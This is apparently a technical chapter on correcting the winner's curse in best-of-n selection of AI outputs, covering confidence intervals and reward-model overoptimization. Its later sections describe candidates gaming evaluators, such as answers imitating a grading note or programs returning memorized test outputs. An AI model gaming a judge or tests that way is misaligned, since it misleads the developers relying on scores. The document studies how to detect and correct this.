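
The standard error is the square root of the variance, here 4.1 percentage points. For a program chosen in advance, the 95% lower bound uses z = 1.645 and is 71.2%.

That lower bound is often too high for a winner. If all 16 programs had a true pass rate of 70%, the highest of their scores would average about 78%, so a winning score like this one would be typical and the bound of 71.2% would be above the true rate. The bound holds only if the winner's error is below 1.645 standard errors. When the programs are equally good, the winner has the largest error of the 16, so the bound holds only if all 16 errors are below that limit. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power 16, or 44%.

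The two-sided interval fails less often but still too often. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) found in *Inference on Winners* that its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true value, is reasonable with two candidates but can be much lower with 10 or 50. For equally good candidates with independent errors, it is 95% with 2 candidates, 78% with 10, 67% with 16 and 28% with 50. Real differences in quality reduce the problem. In the running example, where quality and error have the same variance, an interval of 19.6 points on either side of the winning score contains the winner's quality about 81% of the time.

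### Simultaneous bounds

The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to make the bounds strict enough to hold for all the candidates at once. If each of the 16 bounds has at most a 5%/16 = 0.31% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The winner is one of the 16, so its bound also has at most a 5% chance of failing. The correction raises z to 2.73 and lowers the winning program's bound from 71.2% to 66.7%.

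The correction doesn't depend on how the errors are related, or even on how the developer chose the winner. The price is a wider margin, though it grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | z | Lower bound for a score of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 71.2% |
| 16 | 2.73 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 64.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 61.9% |

Candidates usually face the same tests, so their errors are correlated and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes a less strict correction that requires every candidate's result on every item. The analyst resamples the items many times, using the same resampled items for all candidates, and records the largest standardized error among them each time. A high percentile of those errors then replaces the Bonferroni z. If every pair of the 16 programs had an error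 correlation of 0.9, z would fall to about 2.14 and the lower bound would rise to 69.1%.

Strong correlation also makes the ordinary bound less misleading. The same paper simulated choosing a top-scoring model in 12 families of related models. An ordinary bound designed to hold 99.5% of the time held in 99.32% to 99.5% of the simulations, and a selection-adjusted bound held in at least 99.75%. Selection probably had so little effect because related models tend to miss the same items.

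#### When the normal approximation fails

The formula treats the number of passed tests as normally distributed. For 78 passes out of 100, this approximation is acceptable but makes the lower bounds slightly too high. An exact binomial calculation gives lower bounds of about 70% without the correction and 65% with it.

The approximation fails near 100%. A program that passes all 100 tests has an estimated standard error of zero, so the formula puts its lower bound at 100%, no matter how many programs it was selected from. The exact bounds are 97.0% for a program chosen in advance and 94.4% for the best of 16. Winners often pass every test, so the exact version is the safer default.

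### Comparison with 100 fresh tests

A developer can also run the winner on 100 new tests and use the ordinary formula, because the new score played no part in the choice. The bound then depends on how the program does the second time:

| Share of new tests passed | Lower bound from the new tests |
|---|---|
| 78% | 71.2% |
| 74% | 66.8% |
| 70% | 62.5% |

The bound from 100 fresh tests is higher than the Bonferroni bound of 66.7% only if the program passes at least about 74 of them. If all 16 programs had a true pass rate of 70%, the new score would average 70%, and a comparable bound would take about 500 fresh tests. Fresh tests are better when the winner is better than the rest, because the Bonferroni bound is lowered to account for all 15 rivals even then. The developer should decide which bound to report before seeing the new results, because reporting the higher of the two would be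 another selection.

### Conditional and hybrid intervals

The Bonferroni correction adjusts the interval by the same amount whether the winner led by 1 point or by 30. Andrews and colleagues derive a conditional interval that depends on the size of the lead. A candidate wins only if it outscores the runner-up, so with independent errors its score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The conditional interval contains the true values for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low in that truncated distribution.

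For the winning program, the one-sided version gives these lower bounds, with the standard error held at 4.1 points:

| Runner-up's score | Conditional lower bound | Bonferroni lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| 76% | 52.0% | 66.7% |
| 77% | 26.4% | 66.7% |

When the winner is far ahead, the conditional bound is the same as the ordinary one. When the top two scores are close, the bound becomes very wide, because a winning score just above the runner-up's is about as likely under a very low true value as under a moderately low one. These near-ties make the average width of a conditional interval infinite. They are common in best-of-n selection. If the 16 programs were equally good, the winner would lead the runner-up by only about 2 points on average.

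Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid interval, which they build in two steps:

1. Calculate a simultaneous interval with 99.5% coverage.
2. Calculate a conditional interval on the assumption that the true value lies inside the first one, at a slightly stricter level to allow for the 0.5% chance that it doesn't.

The hybrid interval can't extend beyond the simultaneous interval in step 1, so its lower end for the winning program can't fall below 63%, even if the runner-up scored 77%.

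Their main example is a fundraising experiment with 36 versions of a letter and a control letter. The best version raised an average of $1.52 per person, but the next three raised $1.51, $1.42 and $1.40. The table shows the 95% intervals for the winner, along with each method's coverage and median width in simulations based on the same data:

| Interval | Winning letter | Coverage | Median width |
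|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.83 to $2.20 | 92% | $1.88 |
| Simultaneous | $0.40 to $2.63 | 100% | $3.08 |
| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 | 97% | $5.91 |
| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 | 97% | $2.56 |

The hybrid interval is slightly narrower than the ordinary one here, and it excludes the $1.52 that the letter raised. The ordinary interval had 92% coverage, even though the winner's average was too high in practically every simulation. A few large donations raise both a letter's average and its standard error, so letters that won by luck probably had wide intervals too.

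#### What the coverage refers to

A conditional interval has a stronger guarantee than the others because its 95% coverage holds for each candidate separately, among the occasions when that candidate wins. Simultaneous and hybrid intervals guarantee 95% coverage on average over whichever candidates win, but their coverage can fall below that for a weak candidate that wins by chance. Ordinary intervals have the same problem, and in the fundraising simulations their coverage was as low as 65% for one of the letters.

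Conditional coverage matters when the candidates stay the same from run to run, such as five named prompts, and the claim is about one of them. In ordinary best-of-n, "candidate 7" is a new random answer each time, so coverage averaged over winners is enough and there is little reason to accept a wider conditional interval.

### The zoom correction

The conditional and hybrid methods need normal errors with a known or estimable covariance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes an alternative that works when the relationship between the candidates' errors is unknown. Its zoom correction is a simultaneous interval that assigns almost none of its 5% error allowance to candidates too weak to compete for selection.

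In its simpler, step-down form, the lower end of the interval comes from this procedure:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates.
2. If the lowest-scoring candidate is within four margins of the winner, stop and use this margin.
3. Otherwise, drop that candidate, subtract a small amount from the 5% allowance to pay for dropping it, and recalculate the margin for those that remain.
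4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next-lowest candidate.

The cutoff in step 2 is two margins for the upper end, because a winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low.

The method is two-sided, and the two-sided Bonferroni margin for 16 programs is 12.2 points. Four margins is therefore 48.8 points, so the lower end improves only if some programs score below about 29%. Code generation does produce such failures. If 12 of the 16 programs were broken and passed only 10% of their tests, the correction would drop all 12. The lower end would rise from 65.8% to 67.7%, almost exactly what it would be if the system had written only four programs. A developer who dropped the broken programs by eye and then applied Bonferroni to the other four would get nearly the same figure, but without the guarantee.

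Zrnic and Fithian tested the method on four leaderboard examples, two from image recognition and two from Chatbot Arena, and it gave narrower intervals than Bonferroni in all four. They conclude that the hybrid interval is usually the narrowest when its assumptions hold, but that it is wider than necessary when there are many clearly inferior candidates. They suggest using the zoom correction in the hybrid method's first step, which should improve it.

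A lower bound on the winner's value doesn't establish that the winner is the best candidate. In data modeled on a public leaderboard of language models, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best in 0% to 58% of resampled benchmarks. To address which candidate is best, one needs a set of candidates that could plausibly be the best. For the best model by Chatbot Arena win rate, Zrnic and Fithian's set had six models, compared with nine under Bonferroni.

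### Which value the interval is for

An interval can be for the true value of the selected candidate or for that of the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* calls overestimating the first the selective winner's curse and overestimating the second the global winner's curse, and discusses which correction suits which purpose.

The selective version is for someone who will use the chosen option and wants to know what to expect from it, as a developer about to release a best-of-n answer usually does. The global version is for someone who will keep experimenting and wants to know how good the best available option is. Someone who only wants to choose well needs neither correction, because the loss from a wrong choice doesn't depend on the reported figure.

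The paper compared the methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. It measured the difference between the options in standard deviations of a single observation, with 0.2 to 0.5 counting as small to moderate and 0.8 as large. These are its recommendations:

| Aim | Equal options | Small to moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased value of the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
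| Unbiased value of the best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Interval with correct coverage | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Ordinary interval |
| Choosing the better option | Makes no difference | Highest raw average | Highest raw average |

The bootstrap correction resamples the data, measures how much selection raises the winning average in the resamples, and subtracts that amount. Empirical likelihood finds the least reweighting of the observations that makes the larger average equal a proposed value. Its interval contains the values that need little reweighting, and it allows more reweighting when the options are nearly tied.

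For pass-or-fail outcomes, the sample-split and hybrid intervals had too little coverage in small samples, while empirical likelihood intervals stayed close to 95%. This is a reason to be careful with hybrid intervals on small test suites. But the theoretical guarantee for empirical likelihood applies as the sample grows while the gap between the options stays fixed, so it gives little assurance when the gap is small for the sample size.

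The table is hard to apply directly because the developer doesn't know the true difference, which determines which column applies. It also doesn't show that removing bias can make the estimate less accurate. In the simulated benchmarks of *SOTA or Luck?*, sample splitting left an average bias of 0.06 percentage points in the top model's score. The paper's correction based on smaller samples left 0.21 points, but its typical error was 1.55 points, lower than that of sample splitting.

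### The effective number of candidates

When candidates' scores are correlated, there are fewer independent chances for a lucky score than there are candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, measured this for prompts. It used only two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on three text classification tasks. The study recorded whether each prompt produced the right answer on each item, then repeated the selection many times on random subsets of prompts and items.

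Pools of 105 to 111 prompts were equivalent to only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts, by two different estimates. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, with a hundred equivalent to roughly 2 to 4 independent prompts, compared with 14 to 24 per hundred for handwritten prompts and paraphrases.

The preprint compared six ways to report the winner's accuracy:

- the uncorrected score
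- a simple split of the items
- a correction that counts every candidate as independent
- the same correction with the effective number of candidates
- cross-fitting
- a bootstrap correction

Counting every candidate overcorrected so badly that the result was worse than no correction. For example, if each prompt's score has a standard error of 4 points, the largest error averages 10.1 points among 105 independent candidates but only 3.4 among 3. Using the effective number of candidates gave a mean squared error no higher than any other method's.

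This doesn't make the effective number safe for a lower bound. One of the preprint's two estimates is the participation ratio, which for candidates with the same variance and an error correlation of ρ between every pair is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

With 105 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3.9 effective candidates. But the largest of the 105 errors would average 1.8 standard errors, the same as the largest of about 17 independent errors. If all the prompts were equally good, a "95%" lower bound that allowed for only 3.9 candidates would hold about 71% of the time.

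The preprint's results also support this. Its largest overestimate was 8.8 percentage points, for the best of 100 prompts on 100 items. One prompt's score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so two or three independent prompts would produce an overestimate of less than 5 points. For an interval, resampling the items for all candidates together is more reliable, because it uses the actual correlations between candidates instead of reducing them to one number.

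### Persistent error

These intervals account only for luck in the choice of tests or for random variation between an LLM judge's calls, so they don't cover persistent error. For the winning program, a lower bound of 66.7% applies only to tests like those in the suite, not to behavior that no test covers.

In the running example, the judge's call noise has a variance of 40. With one call per candidate, the two-sided Bonferroni interval extends 18.7 points on either side of the winning score and contains the winner's true quality about 78% of the time. With 100 calls per candidate, the margin shrinks to 1.9 points and the interval contains the true quality only about 10% of the time. The interval is now a precise and reliable estimate of the judge's long-run average score, but the target is true quality. For a deterministic reward model, the interval would have zero width.

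An interval for true quality requires trusted labels, either on the winner or on a sample used to estimate the size of the evaluator's total error. If the total error variance of 100 comes from such a sample and the prior is sound, the posterior distribution described earlier gives a 95% interval of 58.6 to 86.4 for a winner that scored 85.

### What to report

A reader can check a claim about a selected candidate only if the report states:

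- how many candidates the system tried, including discarded ones and those from earlier rounds
- the rule that picked the winner, including any filters and how it broke ties
- the score that won, labeled as the selecting score
- the corrected estimate and the method behind it
- the interval or lower bound, its confidence level, and whether it is for the winner, the best candidate or the selection rule
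- the evaluator that produced each of these figures, with its version and exact prompt or test suite

For the 16 programs, such a report could read: "We generated 16 programs, ran each on 100 random tests, and kept the one that passed the most. It passed 78%. There were no ties, and we applied no filters. On 100 new tests from the same source, which we used only for this report, it passed 74%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 67% on its pass rate. All the tests came from version 2 of our test generator, and we have not checked behavior that its tests don't cover."

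## When a very high score is evidence of an error

Under linear shrinkage, a higher score always raises the estimate of a candidate's quality. This works when errors are normally distributed, but some evaluators are accurate most of the time and occasionally very wrong. A judge might give full marks to an answer that imitates a grading note, or a program might pass a test suite by recognizing the inputs and returning memorized outputs. Selecting for high scores makes such candidates common among winners, even though they are rare in a random sample.

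### A rare error of 60 points

Suppose that the scores in the running example have no upper limit, as with many reward models, and that 2% of candidates gain a spurious 60 points regardless of their quality. Their scores average 120 instead of 60. The expected quality of a candidate that scores 110 then depends on which group it comes from:

- Without the bonus, the score is 50 points above its group's average, so the expected quality is 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 85.
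- With the bonus, the score is 10 points below its group's average, so the expected quality is 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 55.

Candidates without the bonus are 49 times as common, but a candidate with the bonus is about 400 times as likely to score close to 110. The odds that this one has the bonus are therefore about 8 to 1, and its expected quality is only 58. The same calculation at other scores gives:

| Score | Chance of the bonus | Expected quality | Linear shrinkage by half |
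|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.5% | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| 95 | 8% | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| 100 | 29% | 71.3 | 80.0 |
| 110 | 89% | 58.2 | 85.0 |
| 130 | Over 99.9% | 65.0 | 95.0 |

Linear shrinkage gives an almost exactly right estimate for a score of 85, but its estimate for a score of 110 is 27 points too high. In this example, an accurate correction also changes which candidate to choose, because one that scores 95 is a much better choice than one that scores 110.

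A regression on labeled random candidates doesn't solve the problem. The bonus adds to the variance of the scores, which lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.37. The fitted line predicts a quality of 69 for a score of 85, which is too low, and 78 for a score of 110, which is far too high.

More candidates mean more chances for the error to appear, and a candidate with the bonus usually wins:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the bonus | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
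|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 78 | 67 |
| 16 | 28% | 95 | 69 |
| 100 | 87% | 123 | 66 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 146 | 73 |

Going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the winner's score by 28 points and lowers its quality by 3. Quality recovers with 1,000 candidates because about 20 of them have the bonus, and the highest-scoring of those is usually a fairly good answer.

Capping the scores hides the error without removing it. If the evaluator recorded every score above 100 as 100, about 89% of the candidates at the cap would have the bonus, and their average quality would be about 63.

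### Falling true reward in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured a decline of this kind in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, used each proxy to select answers, and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

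They described the best-of-n results with a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here gold reward is measured from its average for unselected answers, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The quantity d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.35 for 16 candidates, 1.90 for 100 and 2.43 for 1,000. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, it would peak at about 147 candidates and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

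Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the form predicted the new results well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward declined less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because expected quality would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping. Noise that isn't normal could also cause a decline even if it is independent of quality, as the 60-point bonus does.

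The experiment measures the proxies' errors against another reward model, the gold model, so it doesn't measure how the gold model itself differs from human judgment. The generators and reward models were from the GPT-3 family, so the shape of the curve is more useful today than the number of candidates at which any particular proxy peaked.

### Heavy-tailed error

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* found that the outcome of strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results for what happens when one keeps only candidates above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, for every t > 0:

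e^(t × x) × (chance of exceeding x) → infinity as x → infinity

Suppose that a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and that we select only candidates scoring above a threshold. If the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the selected candidates approaches the overall average as the threshold rises, so selection eventually does no better than picking at random. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality instead grows without limit.

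The difference comes from how a very high score is most likely to arise. With the normal distributions of the running example, a score 50 points above the mean most likely combines 25 points of quality with 25 of error. That combination is about 500 times as likely as average quality with 50 points of error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very large error becomes the more likely explanation once the score is high enough.

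A light tail gives little protection at the scores a developer will see. Even with the 60-point bonus, the error is technically light-tailed because it is a mixture of two normal distributions. Expected quality eventually rises again, but doesn't return to 75 until the score reaches 150.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found none high enough to matter for their theory. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but a distribution of scores doesn't show which high scores are mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also say that their independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

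### Changing the selection rule

If quality falls at the highest scores, a developer can change how the system chooses. Researchers have tested using fewer candidates, choosing less strictly, and penalizing unfamiliar answers. None of these changes corrects the winner's score, so the developer still needs a fresh score or a fitted correction for the report.

#### Fewer candidates

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best number of candidates from a single labeled sample:

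1. Collect ordinary candidates, and get both an evaluator score and a trusted score for each.
2. Replace each evaluator score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. For a given n, weight each trusted score by n × u^(n − 1) and take the average. This estimates the true quality of a best-of-n winner.
4. Find the n at which this estimate stops rising.

The weight is how many times more likely best-of-n is than a random pick to return a candidate at that percentile. For n = 16, it is 13.8 at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 at the median.

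The labels therefore need to be for high-scoring candidates. With 100 candidates, about 63% of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, and a random sample of 400 would include only about four candidates from that group. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the trusted scores could come from an LLM judge or a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. In that case, the method finds the best n according to that judge or model.

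The search for a single turning point relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one peak or trough as the number of candidates, n, grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too general. In the 60-point example, average quality peaks at about 16 candidates, falls until about 100 and then rises again, and bounding quality at very high and very low values wouldn't change this. Plotting the estimate for every n under consideration is safer than relying on the point where its slope is zero, because that point could be a trough.

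#### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, which HedgeTune can also tune, generates candidates as best-of-n does but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and with a very large λ the highest-scoring candidate is almost always picked.

Suppose three candidates score 110, 85 and 80, and λ is 0.05. Their chances of selection are 66%, 19% and 15%. In the 60-point example, their expected qualities are about 58, 72 and 70, so softening raises the expected quality of the choice from 58 to 63. If the scores had been 85, 80 and 75, softening would have lowered the expected quality from about 72 to 70. Softening only limits how often a very high score wins, without identifying the bad candidate, and it loses some quality when the highest scorer is the best choice.

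Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their evaluator was perfect except among its top scores, where they made higher scores mean lower quality. When this affected only the top 5% of answers, the best softening gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning either n or λ kept it close to its peak. Where the evaluator was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks an answer at random.

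*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the quality lost by ordinary best-of-n and by soft selection. The limit for best-of-n depends on the evaluator's largest error on any answer. The limit for soft selection depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a penalty for choosing less strictly. Soft selection therefore looks better when the worst errors are much larger than the rest, although a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

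The experiment used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, up to 256 candidates per prompt, and an LLM judge as the standard. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse as candidates were added, and softening reduced the decline. But the normalized harmlessness scores in that test all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so both effects were small. A strong reward model raised the scores far more than any choice of λ did with the weak one. Choosing λ also requires trusted scores, as choosing n does.

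#### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual candidates that look unlike the generator's usual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers as training data. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for unusual ones. The selection score is then:

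selection score = reward − λ × prediction error

Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels. It also requires access to the reward model's internal states, so the method can't be used with test suites or most commercial LLM judges. The developer still needs some labels to choose λ, which here sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per problem. Each cell shows the accuracy of the selected answers at the best number of candidates, then at 512:

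| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone came within a point of the combination at 512 candidates, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from preferring typical answers rather than from correcting the reward.

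Part of the penalty's effect may come from format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required final line, which typical answers include. Such a penalty will catch strange answers that the evaluator scores too highly, but it won't catch a mistake that the generator makes routinely. It may also reject a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

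### Is Bayesian estimation enough?

A Bayesian could object that the 60-point example shows only that the first model was wrong. Once the model includes the bonus, Bayes' rule gives the correct 58 for a score of 110 without a special selection rule. Stuart Armstrong had similarly argued that an AI system could avoid Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about what people value. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replied that this doesn't fully work even for the regressional type, and withdrew his earlier claim that it did.

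Demski's main objection is that Bayesian estimates are guaranteed to be right on average only if the prior is correct, or at least if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Otherwise a system can keep making estimates with the same bias despite plenty of evidence against them. He would instead require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size. In an example from the discussion under the post, options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated system would lower those estimates, and its highest-rated options might then be ones rated 0.989.

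Demski points out that calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection at extreme values that the system has rarely encountered. Where someone may be gaming the measure, he thinks the choice probably needs some randomness. He cites quantilization, which picks at random from the top few percent of an ordinary range of actions and is closely related to soft best-of-n.

In what appears to be his reply, Armstrong accepts that the truth has to be among the hypotheses, but argues that human values can be defined by a procedure that guarantees this. He also disputes Demski's claim that the system could sacrifice the true values entirely if they had less than half the probability. He argues that if losing any key ingredient of value is very bad, the system has a strong reason to protect all of them. Demski agrees that this kind of information would help but doubts that it would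 solve the problem completely.

Another commenter argued that a well-calibrated system would recognize unfamiliar options, assume they were about average until it had good evidence otherwise, and ask its overseers about them. Demski answered that asking eventually stops being worthwhile. After that, the highest estimates may still belong to strange options that would be very good under most of the remaining hypotheses and terrible under a few.

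*AISC team report*, a 2023 post on softer forms of optimization, argues that an ideal prior would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the available knowledge allows, but that nobody can write one down or compute with it exactly. The report adds that the best-looking options usually lie where there is little data, so their estimates depend mostly on the prior.

That last point applies directly to best-of-n. Here is the expected quality that Bayes' rule gives if the developer assumes different shares of candidates with the 60-point bonus:

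| Assumed share with the bonus | Expected quality at a score of 85 | Expected quality at a score of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.4 | 58.2 |
| 0.2% | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| 0.02% | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| None | 72.5 | 85.0 |

The assumption has little effect on the answer for a score of 85 but determines it for a score of 110. A random sample of 100 labeled candidates can't settle whether the assumption is right, because an error that affects 0.2% of candidates would be missing from 82% of such samples.

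Demski's objection therefore seems right for a developer who has only a prior and ordinary data. But the original dispute was about powerful systems pursuing uncertain goals, where the extreme cases might be impossible to test safely. Testing extreme cases is easier with best-of-n, because a developer can usually generate outputs with extreme scores on purpose and have someone check them.

### Labeling the highest scorers

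The check has five steps:

1. Generate and score candidates for many prompts, with the same system and evaluator that will be used in practice. Subtract each prompt's median score from its candidates' scores. The median is better than the mean here, because a single spurious 60 points would raise the mean of 16 scores by 3.8.
2. Divide the candidates into bands by their lead over the median, with narrow bands at the top, such as the highest 1%, the next 4% and the next 15%.
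3. Get fresh labels, from people or hidden tests, for a random selection from each band. Also label a few ordinary candidates for each of these prompts, and subtract their average from the prompt's other labels.
4. Plot the average label in each band against its average score, with standard errors, and add the line that linear shrinkage predicts.
5. Read the answers in any band that falls well below the line, and look for something they have in common.

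If the points follow the line, linear shrinkage is adequate over the range tested. If they level off, the developer can use each band's average label as the corrected score. If they start to fall, the developer should also fix the evaluator, filter out the faulty answers or change the selection rule.

A large error is easy to find this way. In the 60-point example, about 1.8% of candidates score above 105, and 96% of those have the bonus. Scoring 560 candidates, or 35 prompts with 16 each, would produce about ten candidates above 105. Their labels would average about 63, with a standard error of about 3, well below the 92 that linear shrinkage predicts. Ten candidates chosen at random would include no case of the error 82% of the time.

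A check that finds no large errors applies only to the number of candidates tested per prompt. Suppose a developer labels the winners for 100 prompts with 16 candidates each and finds no large errors. Because a candidate with a 60-point bonus would nearly always have won, this is evidence about all 1,600 candidates, and the 95% upper limit on the error's frequency is about 3 in 1,600, or 0.19%. If the error occurred at that rate and the developer moved to 100 candidates per prompt, it would still appear among the candidates for about 17% of prompts. The top scorers therefore need checking again whenever the number of candidates per prompt increases.
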